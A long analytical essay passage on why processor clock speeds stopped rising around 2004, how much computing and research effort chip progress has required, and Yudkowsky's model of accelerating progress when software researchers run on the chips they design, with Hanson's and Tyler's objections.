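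Borkar started from a threshold voltage of 450 millivolts and lowered it by 15% per generation, which he estimated would make each micrometre of transistor width leak about five times as much current. The total transistor width on a chip was also growing by about 50% per generation, so the chip's leakage current would rise 7.5-fold. Because the supply voltage was falling, leakage power would rise about fivefold. On those assumptions, a chip that lost one watt to leakage would lose 125 watts three generations later, while the power doing useful work stayed the same.

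Current also leaked through the gate's insulation. Dennard's rules require this layer to get thinner along with everything else, and by the early 2000s it was only a few atoms thick in experimental devices. Electrons can pass straight through such a thin barrier, an effect called tunnelling.

Chipmakers could keep lowering the voltage and lose ever more power to leakage, or hold the voltage steady and let the switching power rise with the clock speed. Both choices made the chip hotter. The 2003 industry roadmap already allowed for this. It projected that the supply voltage of fast processors would fall from 1.2 volts in 2004 to 1.0 volts two generations later, in 2010, whereas Dennard's rules would have lowered it to about 0.6 volts.

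### Intel's 10 GHz processor

Intel designed the Pentium 4 for very high clock speeds, and its NetBurst architecture had an unusually long pipeline. In February 2002, Markoff reported in *The Increase in Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* that Intel had run part of a processor at 10 GHz at room temperature. Later that month, according to AnandTech, Intel said at its developer forum that it had "positive indications" that NetBurst could reach 10 GHz. In March, Intel's Gelsinger predicted that the typical desktop computer of 2010 would have a 30 GHz processor, according to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002).

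The public demonstrations were less impressive. *Intel Developer Forum Spring 2002* (Shimpi, 2002) reports that a 4 GHz Pentium 4 shown in February was liquid-cooled and ran only a program that displayed the chip's frequency. In September, Intel announced that it had shown one running at 4.7 GHz. According to *Intel Developer Forum Fall 2002* (Shimpi, 2002), the chip ran reliably at 4.1 GHz with special cooling, but the system crashed when the testers pushed it to 4.684 GHz.

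The chips on sale still followed the trend. Intel introduced a 3.06 GHz Pentium 4 in November 2002, having doubled the clock speed in two years. Its next major design, code-named Tejas, was supposed to start at 7 GHz or more, but TechSpot reports that an early sample drew 150 watts at only 2.8 GHz. The existing Pentium 4 made with the same 90-nanometre process drew about 84 watts at that speed. Intel cancelled Tejas and its server version in May 2004.

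In October the company also gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4. A spokesman said that Intel could make such a chip but would need more resources to do it in high volume (Singer, 2004, *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*). Intel would concentrate on dual-core processors instead. The fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz and gave off up to 115 watts. Leakage accounted for 35 to 50% of that, depending on which source AnandTech consulted.

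Semiconductor Engineering (2014) looked back ten years after that chip's release. Intel had just announced a processor with a base speed of 4.0 GHz, a gain of 5% in a decade. The new chip had four cores, about eleven times as many transistors, and a rated power of 88 watts. Some of IBM's processors ran at more than 5 GHz, but none came near 30 GHz.

### The roadmaps' forecasts

The industry's roadmap, the ITRS, raised its clock-speed figures just before the trend broke. Design & Reuse gives the figures from the 1999 edition, Kahng (2002) those from the 2001 edition, and ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) those from the 2003 edition. Erik DeBenedictis, a Sandia engineer who joined the roadmap effort in 2005, compared later editions with what happened in Muehlhauser's interview *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014).

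| Edition | Forecast clock speed | Intel's processors in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3.5 GHz in 2004 | 3.8 GHz |
| 2001 | 11.5 GHz in 2010 | Below 4 GHz |
| 2003 | 15.1 GHz in 2010 | Below 4 GHz |
| 2005 | 28.4 GHz in 2014 | 4.0 GHz |
| 2007 | 7.9 GHz in 2014 | 4.0 GHz |

The 1999 edition projected that clock speeds would grow about 18% a year between 2002 and 2005. They then rose much faster for a few years, and the next editions started from a higher level and projected steeper growth. The more recent data made the long-range forecasts worse, because the extra growth came partly from a source that was running out.

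According to the 2007 edition, clock speed had historically doubled with each generation, with a factor of about 1.4 coming from faster transistors and another 1.4 from shorter pipeline stages. Pipeline stages could not keep getting shorter, because the clock signal breaks down when a cycle is shorter than 6 to 8 times the delay of one simple circuit. Processors had gone from 32 of these delays per cycle to about 25 in a single generation. The editions before 2007 took this limit into account and projected that once cycles had shrunk to 12 delays, frequency would grow only with transistor speed.

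Moore had corrected his own forecast in the same way in 1975, when he saw that one source of growth was nearly exhausted. But this time the correction was not enough. Transistors were getting about 17% faster each year, and at that rate clock speeds would have risen from 3.06 GHz in 2002 to about 10 GHz in 2010. A causal model that included pipelines but not heat was still too high by a factor of two and a half.

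The missing information was in another table of the 2003 edition, which limited the power of a fast processor to 149 watts in 2003, rising to 218 watts in 2010. Over the same period, the edition projected five times as many transistors per chip, a clock five times as fast, and a drop in voltage from 1.2 to 1.0 volts. If each transistor's capacitance shrinks in proportion to its feature size, to about 0.42 of its earlier value, switching power rises about 7.4-fold to some 1,100 watts, which is five times the limit even before leakage. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the same share of transistors is switching at any moment, and designers could have used more of the chip for memory, which switches less. By 2018, however, the same calculation gives about 4,900 watts against a limit of 300.

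Outsiders relied on these numbers. The source note for Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* cites the roadmap's 2002 update for every point from 2001 to 2016. Most of those points were forecasts, so the chart's steady later growth was not evidence that clock speeds would keep rising.

### Whether the industry foresaw the break

Sebastian Nickel, a researcher, searched the technical literature for warnings and wrote to people in the industry. His findings, in *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, show that the physics was publicly known. Dennard's group at IBM and Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead at Caltech had all described the principles of scaling in 1972, according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that leakage does not scale and called it a particular concern for small memory circuits. In 1995 Davari,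 Dennard and Shahidi published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. They discussed both kinds of leakage in detail and concluded that neither would cause much trouble before 2004, the year Intel abandoned its plans. A standard 1995 textbook also said that power was becoming a dominant concern and that no new technology seemed ready to solve it.

But Nickel was puzzled that the roadmaps discussed leakage in 2001 yet kept forecasting very high clock speeds until 2007. Before then, when they listed reasons clock speed would grow more slowly, they mentioned heat only as an argument against very deep pipelines. The 2007 edition added a total power limit of around 120 watts and cut the growth of clock speed from 17% to about 8% a year.

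One explanation is that the figures were never meant as predictions. The roadmaps described them as targets and marked many as having no known solution. Nickel asked industry insiders whether the earlier editions had missed the break, or had set ambitious targets until failure was unavoidable. Only Dennard addressed the question. He said he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", but that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game" and that Texas Instruments had quit far too early.

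Dennard's answer suggests why a firm might pursue a target it expects to miss. If Intel stopped trying to raise clock speeds and its rivals found a way, it could lose much of its market. If it kept trying and failed, it would lose the money it had spent on some designs. As Nickel noted, whether a bet is sensible depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. An outsider who reads such a target as the most likely outcome will therefore expect too much.

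This can't be the whole explanation, because Intel spent money on Tejas and announced it publicly. A company may publish a number it doubts, but it is unlikely to design a product around a speed it thinks it can't reach. Gelsinger also seems to have been sincerely optimistic in his 2001 talk. He explained that rising power ruled out "business as usual", proposed chips with several cores, and then predicted 20 to 30 GHz for 2010 anyway. His causal analysis was right, but he didn't base his forecast on it, presumably because engineers had overcome so many earlier problems. Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* likewise reports that Intel expected to ship chips of 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade while "scrambling" to reduce their power consumption.

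DeBenedictis thought customers had forced the change. In his account, the industry had told them to expect faster clocks, but they insisted on less than 200 watts per chip, even though programs for several cores are harder to write. Muehlhauser had heard instead that manufacturers saw several cores as the quickest way to keep up the progress everyone was used to. The two accounts agree that the limit depended on more than the physics of how much heat a given speed would produce. It also depended on how much heat customers would accept and on the price of cooling.

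### Limits that engineers got past

Dennard's remark about losing bets had plenty of history behind it. According to *Dark silicon, Shiny objects, and the uncertain future*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, people in 1998 expected Moore's law to end within three to five years because of the wavelength of light. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and features smaller than the wavelength blur. The blurring is real, but the smallest printable feature also depends on the lens, the mask and the way the light strikes it. From around 2000, engineers distorted the shapes on the mask so that they would blur into the right ones. They also used masks that shift the phase of the light to sharpen the edges. By 2014 Intel was selling processors made with a 22-nanometre process.

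The roadmap's own warning is better documented than the slides, which give one lecturer's memory of a common opinion. In 1999 the roadmap described a possible "100 nm wall" that might block further shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition said the industry might reach this wall as early as 2003. Nobody had a solution that factories could use for the requirements beyond it. According to Nickel, articles from 2000 about the wall particularly emphasised tunnelling through the gate insulation. But Intel was selling 90-nanometre processors in 2004.

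A new insulating material eventually dealt with the tunnelling. The insulation had to be thin because the gate controls the transistor through its capacitance, which rises as the layer gets thinner. Capacitance also rises with the material's dielectric constant, or k, so a high-k material let engineers make the layer thicker and keep the same capacitance. Work on high-k materials began in the mid-1990s. According to the 2001 roadmap, chips might need them by about 2005, and Intel launched chips that used them in 2007. Nickel concluded that the problem had been easy to foresee, but that nobody could tell in advance which solutions would work.

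The same insiders could also underestimate how fast they would get past an obstacle. Markoff reported that the previous roadmap had forecast transistor gates no shorter than 140 nanometres by early 2002, but the most advanced designs had already reached 90. This progress helped Intel build its 10 GHz test circuit, and it came shortly before the roadmaps began to forecast clock speeds that were far too high.

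### What distinguished the better forecasts

The table includes Moore's correction of 1975 alongside the later cases.

| Forecast | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1975: doubling time will lengthen to two years | Separated the sources of growth and found one nearly used up | Right about the rate, though the slowdown came sooner |
| Intel, 1989: over 250 MHz in 2000 | Extrapolation | Six times too low |
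| Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, 1995: leakage manageable until 2004 | Device physics | Right |
| Common view, 1998: Moore's law ends in three to five years | Wavelength of light | Wrong |
| Borkar, 1999: the trends in speed, size and power can't all continue | Power calculation | Right, though he did not predict which would stop |
| Roadmap, 1999: possible wall at 100 nm by 2005 | No known manufacturing solution | Engineers got past it |
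| Gelsinger, 2001: 20 to 30 GHz in 2010 | Extrapolation, despite the known power problem | At least five times too high |
| Roadmap, 2003: 15 GHz in 2010 | Growth in transistor speed | About four times too high |

These are too few cases to give either method a meaningful success rate, and people are more likely to remember dramatic failures. But the cases suggest when a physical argument deserves more weight than a graph.

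The two kinds of leakage are worth comparing because the same engineers worried about both at the same time. Tunnelling depended on the thickness of an insulating layer. Engineers had made that layer thin only to get capacitance, which another material could also provide. Leakage below the threshold depends on temperature, and a new insulator doesn't change the thermal energy of electrons. In early 2005, AnandTech expected high-k materials to turn leakage into a mere nuisance and saw a future for faster single cores. The materials arrived, and Intel expected them to cut leakage through the gate more than a hundredfold, but clock speeds hardly rose.

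So a limit set by a fixed quantity is more reliable than one set by known techniques. A forecaster can try to tell them apart by asking what would have to change for the limit to disappear. If a better mask or another material would be enough, many well-funded engineers are probably already working on it. Progress along the existing path is likely to stop if the change would have to be in the chip's temperature or the way a transistor switches. Even then, the limit applies only to a particular kind of device. DeBenedictis mentioned a tunnelling transistor that would use less power, though he thought it would help for only a few generations.

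A physical limit must also be close to current technology to be useful in a forecast. Landauer's limit, the best-known minimum for the energy of a computation, was about 50,000 times smaller than the energy a logic operation used in 2014, and it applies only to operations that destroy information. A forecaster relying on it in 2001 would have seen no obstacle to 30 GHz processors. Borkar's calculation was more useful because it started from the power of existing chips and showed that power would exceed any practical limit within a few chip generations.

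His argument also didn't depend on guessing what engineers would fail to invent. He checked whether several forecasts could be true together, given a formula that connects them. Multiplying numbers from the roadmap's own tables would have provided the same check. Trend extrapolation is especially prone to producing inconsistent forecasts because forecasters usually extend each curve separately. An important weakness of the check is that it doesn't show which of the conflicting trends will end. In this case, the number of transistors kept growing while clock speed stopped increasing, and designers used the extra transistors for more cores.

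That shift reduced the error for anyone who had extrapolated a broader measure. According to Muehlhauser, computations per dollar stayed on trend until at least early 2011, seven years after clock speeds levelled off. Wallace could therefore point out that the trend most forecasters cared about had continued after one of the trends behind it ended. Progress can also continue at a slower rate after a trend breaks. *the pace of progress 4 years later* reconsiders an earlier claim that physical constraints make trends stop suddenly, and finds that DRAM scaling did slow suddenly but then continued fairly steadily at the lower rate.

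The cases partly support Yudkowsky's side. They show that causal reasoning can beat a well-established graph, but the successful arguments used measured quantities and tested formulas, so they are closer to his strong inside view than to the weak one. Those arguments also pointed to slower progress than the graph did. In the one case above where progress was much faster than a trend forecast, Intel's 1989 prediction, the people who knew the causes best had not predicted the speed-up.

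## Whether each chip generation needs more computing and research than the last

Wallace explained the steady doubling time by arguing that each generation of chips needed more computing to design than the last. This combines two claims, that engineers can't design chips without computers and that the amount of computing they need keeps growing. It also suggests that engineers with more computing than they needed would make faster progress. Each of these claims could be true even if the next one is false.

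### Old computers and sealed ones

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky replied to Tim Tyler, a commenter who kept pointing out that chips already help engineers improve chips. To find out how much this help matters, Yudkowsky asked how much later the next generation of chips would arrive if Intel's engineers in 2008 could use only 1998-era computers. He also asked how much earlier it would arrive if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that they could use but not copy.

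He guessed that the doubling time would change little in either case, from 18 months to perhaps 19 with the old computers or 17 with the new ones. He supposed that Intel spent little on computers compared with salaries and factories, so a lack of computing power probably wasn't holding its engineers back. But he had never worked at Intel, and he invited corrections from anyone who had.

Taking computers away tests whether engineers need them, while adding better ones tests whether engineers are short of them. The results can be very different. Suppose that engineers spend a fraction f of each generation waiting for computers, and the rest on thinking, experiments and building equipment. If the computers become s times as fast, a generation that used to take a time T now takes

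T × (1 − f + f/s)

With an 18-month doubling time, computers become about 100 times as fast in ten years, so s is 100 for the sealed computers. If f is about 5.6%, they shorten 18 months to 17, and even infinitely fast computers would save only a month. For the old computers s is 1/100, and with the same f the 18 months become almost ten years, so engineers can depend heavily on computers and still gain little from better ones.

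Yudkowsky's guess of 19 months makes sense only if Intel could make up for slow machines by using more of them. When another commenter objected that nobody could simulate the newest chips on 1998 hardware, Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and that the cost would still be an insignificant share of its income.

### A former Intel engineer's answer

A commenter who signed as Jed, apparently the forum user Jed_Harris, thought Yudkowsky was wrong and that progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. He had worked at Intel, where he spent two years running an AI lab in process engineering, the part of the company that develops manufacturing methods.

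One of his examples came from chip design. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest chains of circuits, called critical paths, which engineers find with physically realistic simulations. More accurate simulations let them leave a smaller safety margin, but the available computing power usually limited the accuracy. The other example came from manufacturing. A colleague had written software for watching electrical activity in a working chip through an electron microscope, and used it to trace serious manufacturing problems that nobody else could diagnose.

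Yudkowsky asked Jed to estimate the effect of the 1998 and 2018 computers. Jed answered a slightly different question, about engineers who always have computers from ten years ahead or ten years behind. He was moderately sure that chip design time would scale closely with computing power, so design would be hundreds of times faster with the future machines. Process development, however, requires many physical experiments that faster computers would not speed up. He suspected that computing would still help there, but he had never been a process designer, so he conservatively assumed it would have no effect.

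The manufacturing process determines how many transistors fit on a chip, so on Jed's conservative assumption, Moore's law in the strict sense would hardly change. This is close to what Yudkowsky had guessed. But designers would use the transistors differently. If simulations were easy to run, Jed expected designers to try more radical designs, such as chips with many more circuits active at once (only about a tenth of the devices on a chip changed state in each clock cycle). With ten-year-old computers, they would leave wider margins, release new designs more slowly and switch to multiple cores sooner. Computing should therefore matter more for forecasts of price-performance than for forecasts of transistor counts.

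Jed knew the work first-hand, but his estimate for design is hard to accept as it stands. A hundredfold faster computer could make design a hundred times faster only if engineers spent almost all their time waiting for results. His testimony is better evidence that simulation limits the quality of designs than that it takes up nearly the whole schedule.

### Where chip design uses computers

Engineers use design automation software to lay out, simulate and check chips before manufacture. They first describe what the chip should do in something like a programming language, and test the description by simulation. Other programs then place the transistors, route the wires between them and calculate whether signals will arrive on time. EnterpriseTech's *Inside Intel's 610K Core EDA System* (2013), based on interviews with two executives who ran Intel's computers, reports that logic design used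 70% of the computing in a chip project and physical design the other 30%.

Verification, or testing the chip's logic, can't cover every case. A circuit with 128 input lines has 2^128 possible input patterns, far too many to try, so engineers run as many tests as they can and stop when they are confident enough. Nallapa, Austin and colleagues (2009), in *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings*, report more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for each chip design, for several quarters. Engineers also use emulation, loading the design into reprogrammable hardware that behaves like the future chip and runs much faster than a software simulation.

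The last step before manufacturing is to calculate the distorted mask shapes that keep very small features from blurring. In 2013 Intel was using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to print features as small as 22 nanometres. According to EnterpriseTech, Intel's Sandy Bridge processor had 60 layers, 20 of them so complex that the calculation needed up to 30,000 processor cores. No team of engineers could do the calculation by hand, and without it the chip's features would print in the wrong shapes. Mask calculation is the clearest case in which computers are needed to make transistors smaller, and not just to use them well.

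Process development relies on computers too. In HPCwire's *Moore's Law* (2016), Intel process designers describe simulating new materials and device structures on large clusters. In one case, 20,000 cores took about a day to produce ten points on a current–voltage curve. Jed was probably right to suspect that his assumption of no effect on manufacturing was too conservative.

### How fast the use of computing has grown

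Intel measures the computing it uses for chip design in units based on its own design software, with one unit equal to a server processor from about 2004. EnterpriseTech gives a total of 200,000 units for 2009 and a projected 690,000 for 2013, or growth of 36% a year. A later Intel presentation puts average growth at about 34% a year over ten years, roughly the 2010s. Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues (2025) expected the whole company's computing needs to keep growing by 30 to 40% a year, or faster, in *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy*.

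Counts of design jobs have grown more slowly. Intel's engineers ran 273 million jobs a week according to Intel's *Increasing EDA Performance & Throughput* (2024). A year later they ran 308 million a week, 13% more, according to Krishnapura and colleagues. But a job can take anywhere from a few seconds to several days, so the number of jobs is a poor measure of the amount of work.

At 34% a year, Intel's design computing doubled every 2.4 years, slightly slower than a transistor count that doubles every two years. Each chip generation therefore used more computing in total, but roughly the same amount per transistor. The comparison is loose because these totals cover all the chips Intel was designing, and the number of designs may have changed.

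Intel's *High-Performance Computing for Silicon Design* (2010) describes the computing demand from mask calculation as growing exponentially with each generation of manufacturing technology. Intel planned for this growth by building separate computing systems for its 45-, 32- and 22-nanometre chips. Nallapa and colleagues report that one pool of machines could handle 20,000 jobs in the first system and 30,000 in the second, with a target of 60,000 for the third.

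These figures show how much computing engineers used, but Wallace's argument depends on how much they needed. Nallapa and colleagues list reduced headcount, shorter development times and more complex chips among the reasons for the growing demand, so some of the extra computing replaced engineers or saved time. Engineers can also always run more verification tests, so they will tend to use as much computing as their budget buys. EnterpriseTech reports that Intel kept its spending on design computing flat while capacity more than tripled, and expected to cut that spending in 2013.

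This may also explain why, as Jed noticed, design cycles stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Another reader was struck that computer speed and chip complexity had grown in exactly the right ratio for this, but that is less of a coincidence if designers decide how much to simulate based on the time and machines they have. The need for computing surely grew too, since smaller features printed with the same light need more correction, but it probably grew less than the amount of computing used.

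The same data allow a rough version of Yudkowsky's experiment with old computers. To match its 2013 capacity with processors from 2004, at two per server, Intel would have needed about 345,000 servers instead of 39,000. It was spending several tens of millions of dollars a year on servers and about four times as much on design software, which it paid for by the server. Nine times as many servers could have cost several hundred million dollars a year, and software licences might have brought the total to a billion or more.

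Intel could have afforded that, but it would not have been the insignificant sum that Yudkowsky expected. Money would also not have solved everything, because Intel's largest design servers had up to a terabyte of memory by 2009, and a job that needs so much memory in one place is hard to divide among small machines. But Yudkowsky was right about what Intel actually spent. Intel (2024) reported that its total spending on information technology was about 2% of revenue in each year from 2021 to 2023.

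### Whether flat clock speeds slowed chip design

Jed said that Intel usually couldn't replace a faster processor with a larger number of slow ones, because it is hard to write software that divides one task among many processors. Yudkowsky reasoned that if engineers depended on the fastest single processors, Moore's law should slow down, since clock speeds had stopped rising in 2004. He asked Jed whether he would predict such a slowdown over the next five or ten years.

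Jed thought programmers had learned to divide well-structured tasks among dozens of cores, and often hundreds, with almost no loss of efficiency, so Intel could probably keep its simulations on pace for another ten years. He expected trouble mainly when engineers wanted to simulate chips in a completely new way, since parallel programs are harder to change. But he couldn't say when that would happen or how much it would matter.

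Another reader was not satisfied and argued that if design tools could not use parallel machines, Moore's law should falter, and if they could, Intel should be able to buy more machines and exceed the old pace. The trend would continue at exactly the same pace only if parallel software improved at just the right rate, which seemed unlikely to this reader.

The 2013 figures resolve part of this. Jed had been too hopeful about the software, since most of Intel's design programs still ran on a single core, and software companies had sped up logic simulation by at most 2.3 times using eight parallel threads. But this mattered less than Yudkowsky's question implied, because Intel ran hundreds of thousands of separate logic simulations a day and could give each one its own core. Capacity grew 3.45-fold between 2009 and 2013, with a factor of about 2.3 coming from more cores and only about 1.5 from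 each core doing more work.

Chips also kept improving. Intel's 4 GHz processor in 2014 had eleven times as many transistors as its fastest Pentium 4 in 2004, which is a doubling every 2.9 years. This may be a slowdown, but two desktop chips are weak evidence, and smaller transistors were also becoming harder to make, which could have contributed. The other reader's puzzle about buying more machines is still unresolved. Intel could have bought many more cores for verification but chose not to, which suggests it did not expect them to bring its chips out much sooner.

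### The research effort behind Moore's law

Computers are only one input to chip research. Four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), published the most widely cited measurement of the whole effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They defined research productivity as the rate of improvement divided by the research effort that produced it. For the rate of improvement, they assumed that Moore's law held, with the transistor count doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014. They noted some talk of a recent slowdown, which would only have strengthened their result.

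Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research effort as the number of researchers that the industry's research spending could have hired. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip manufacturing equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. By this measure, effort rose 18-fold while the doubling time stayed the same, so research productivity fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, or by 6.8% a year. The version published in an economics journal in 2020 also gives the increase as more than 18 times.

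The result depends on which research is included. In 1970 three-quarters of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were, so much of its later research may have had little to do with Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues therefore added up the spending in several other ways. The last column of the table below shows the extra effort each total implies for each successive doubling of the transistor count.

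| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Extra effort per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 14% |
| Each firm's spending weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 10% |
| The same, with conglomerates and newer memory makers at half weight | 11-fold | 12% |
| All research by chip firms, with conglomerates and newer memory makers at half weight | 26-fold | 16% |
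| Intel alone, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 31% |

The figure for Intel alone is a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem, because Intel's research budget grew largely as a result of the company's own growth. In 1971 Intel was a small, young company with 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

Some critics object to measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that a doubling now adds vastly more transistors than one in the 1970s did, so it is unsurprising that it takes more researchers. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, calculate that if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues had conceded that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.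 That is the right question for forecasting a doubling time, because the forecast depends on what it takes to keep percentage growth constant.

Guzey and colleagues also tried to show that the 18-fold figure is fragile. They began with the patent-weighted estimate of an 8-fold increase, then supposed that half of the remaining research went into other products such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a 4-fold increase. They then supposed that the average researcher had become a quarter as productive because the most talented people had moved into software and other fashionable fields, which leaves no increase. Allowing for ageing, bureaucratic companies as well gives a fall. They presented this as a hypothetical exercise and said they found it implausible that the true effort had stayed constant.

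This argument depends most on the assumption about talent, which has the least support. Dividing by wages already adjusts for talent to some extent, since weaker researchers should earn less. Bureaucracy, if it is a real factor, would change the explanation more than the forecast. Companies would still have to spend more on each doubling, but because of their own inefficiency rather than harder problems, and a new kind of researcher might avoid that inefficiency.

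Nintil, a blog on science and technology, checked the data by separating chip manufacturing from chip design. It counted only equipment makers and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips that other firms design. Their combined research effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil took this to agree with the lowest of Bloom and colleagues' estimates, but that estimate covers 43 years. An eightfold rise in 20 years is 11% a year, more than twice as fast. TSMC was also growing quickly in those years, so the figure shares some of the weakness of the one for Intel alone. Nintil concluded that no plausible selection of companies would make research productivity constant.

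The wage adjustment also hides growth in computing. Intel spent the same amount on design computing in 2012 as in 2009 and got far more capacity for it. Bloom and colleagues' method would count this as no increase in effort, or as a small decrease if wages had risen. The 18-fold figure therefore leaves out nearly all the growth in the work done by computers, which Wallace had emphasised.

Bloom and colleagues' data show that chips did get harder for human engineers to improve, and that growth in the number of researchers hid this. But the human effort needed rose by only 10 to 16% per doubling for the industry, according to the table. Kurzweil's answer to Yudkowsky, that machine researchers would merely keep Moore's law going, requires the effort to double each time.

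Including the computing used to design chips narrows the gap. Intel's design computing grew by about 80% every two years, not far from doubling. If all that computing was necessary and counts as research just as human thought does, difficulty may have risen nearly as fast as Kurzweil's answer requires. If much of it went to optional tests or replaced engineers, Yudkowsky's position is stronger. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but nobody can tell where from spending totals and server counts.

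### Whether more computing would bring chips sooner

Most of the direct evidence that extra computing speeds up chipmaking comes from Intel's own IT department, which has an interest in showing its value. Intel (2024) lists a 13-week reduction in design time before the first silicon. Krishnapura and colleagues report that better servers, storage and software let engineers run up to 49% more jobs on the same computing capacity, and equate this with bringing products to market faster. Thirteen weeks is a useful saving in a project that lasts several years, but it applies to product design, and neither document shows that a new manufacturing process arrived any earlier.

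Intel's budget is evidence on the other side. A company that ships a chip late can lose much of its market, as the American memory makers did in the early 1980s. If a few tens of millions of dollars' worth of extra servers could reliably have brought the next generation forward by months, Intel would have had strong reason to buy them, but it kept the budget flat. This reasoning applies only to computing that Intel could buy. A much faster single processor would have helped with the design programs that run on one core, but none was available at any price in 2013.

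The sealed computers of 2018 would not have helped much with that either. Clock speeds rose little in those ten years, so the computers would mainly have given Intel's engineers more cores for the same money, and the engineers could already get more cores by spending more. Yudkowsky's guess of a month or so therefore looks more reasonable for transistor counts than Jed's near-proportional relationship.

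The answer could change if simulations began to replace experiments. Engineers would test a new material on a cluster instead of waiting for a factory to process trial wafers, which would increase f, the share of a generation that depends on computers. Intel's process designers were already doing some of this in 2016. The remaining experiments would still take as long as before, whether a human engineer or an AI system requested them.

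## What happens to the trend when computers do the research

Engineers with faster computers still think at their old speed. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky contrasted them with researchers who are themselves software and run on the chips they design. In his analogy, a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it buys one bond that pays $500 a year. His income rises by half a percent and then stays there. For his wealth to grow exponentially, he would have to keep reinvesting part of everything he earns, including the interest. Yudkowsky thought giving Intel's engineers better computers was more like buying the single bond.

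### The 36-month calculation

Yudkowsky used "Moore's law" loosely here to mean the growth of computing speed. That speed may grow exponentially with calendar time, or with the time researchers have spent thinking, building and experimenting. While the researchers are human, no data can distinguish the two descriptions, because humans experience one year of time per calendar year. Yudkowsky preferred the second because the researchers' work causes the progress.

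Let t be calendar time and y the time that the researchers have experienced. In suitable units, computing speed is e^y. Researchers who run on the chips experience time at a rate equal to that speed, so:

dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where the constant C depends on the starting point. Both y and the speed become infinite when t reaches C.

The same result follows from adding up the doublings. The first takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take 9 calendar months, and the 18 after that take 4.5. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … is 36 months. (This keeps the researchers at one speed throughout each doubling. If they move to faster chips continuously, as in the equation, the total is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.)

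The method works for any research curve, including one with obstacles. Yudkowsky imagined that chips designed by human engineers would stop improving in 2020 and start again after a breakthrough in 2030. The software researchers would meet the same obstacle and spend ten years of their own time on it. If they had started at human speed in 2008, they would have completed eight doublings before reaching the obstacle and be thinking 256 times as fast, so those ten years would take about two weeks of calendar time.

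He also repeated his test with sealed computers from the future. Chips from six doublings ahead would let the software researchers work 64 times as fast, even if they learned nothing from the chips' design. He had guessed that similar computers would save Intel's human engineers about a month per doubling.

Yudkowsky called the scenario not "the tiniest bit realistic". Nobody can do infinite computation in finite time, so the curve has to bend somewhere. He had assumed that robotic hands, sensors, customers and investors would all speed up along with the chips, and that physical limits were still far away. He also thought the model left out the most interesting part, which was that somebody would soon try to make the researchers smarter as well as faster. When he returned to the 36-month sum in 2013, he accepted that the real curve might not have even roughly that shape, and kept only the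 qualitative claim that progress would speed up.

### Hanson's and Tyler's objections

In the comments on the 2008 post, Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out items that even the simplest standard growth models include. Economists normally include several inputs, such as labour and equipment, and allow for diminishing returns to each. Yudkowsky's model has a single input, the researchers' time, and a given amount of it always produces the same percentage improvement.

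Hanson added that growth need not accelerate just because several things help one another grow. Yudkowsky agreed and gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. An optimising compiler can optimise itself, but it gets faster only once. Yudkowsky also conceded that cheaper computing would let people create more software researchers, which was the effect Hanson preferred to study. Hanson's own models had the opposite gap, because their machine workers could become more numerous but not faster or smarter. Hanson told Yudkowsky in 2013 that leaving a factor out of a model did not mean he thought it negligible, a defence Yudkowsky could also make.

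Tim Tyler thought the feedback was already happening. He agreed that Intel's chips did little for Intel directly, but called Yudkowsky's test "the wrong sum" because the chips also help the people who write Intel's design software, the firms that make its screens and keyboards, and everyone who puts useful material on the internet. He attributed the difference between mud huts and skyscrapers to culture and machines, and thought people's brains had stayed the same. If he was right, chip engineers had been getting more capable for decades, and the historical trend already includes the effect. Yudkowsky's calculation holds their ability constant and then adds the benefit of better computers as if it were new.

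Tyler was right that computers had long contributed to the trend, but they had done only part of the research. People did the rest, and their numbers grew much more slowly than computing power. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much the trend could still accelerate if computers took over the human part too.

### An illustration with people and computers

A small model with assumed numbers can show what the answer depends on. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Let S be the performance of chips and R the total research input, and suppose that:

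growth rate of S = c × R / S^φ

Here c is a constant, and φ (phi) describes how quickly chips become harder to improve. If φ is 0, the same research effort always produces the same percentage growth. If φ is 1, researchers must double their effort each time performance doubles in order to keep the same growth rate.

The research input combines human effort H with computers:

R = H^(1−α) × S^α

The model represents computing by S because a fixed budget buys more computing as chips improve, which is roughly what happened at Intel. With a computing share of α, 1% more computing raises the research input by about α%.

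If chip performance has grown at a steady rate, R must have grown exactly as fast as S^φ. Writing g_H and g_S for the growth rates of human effort and chip performance:

(1 − α)g_H + αg_S = φg_S

φ = α + (1 − α)g_H/g_S

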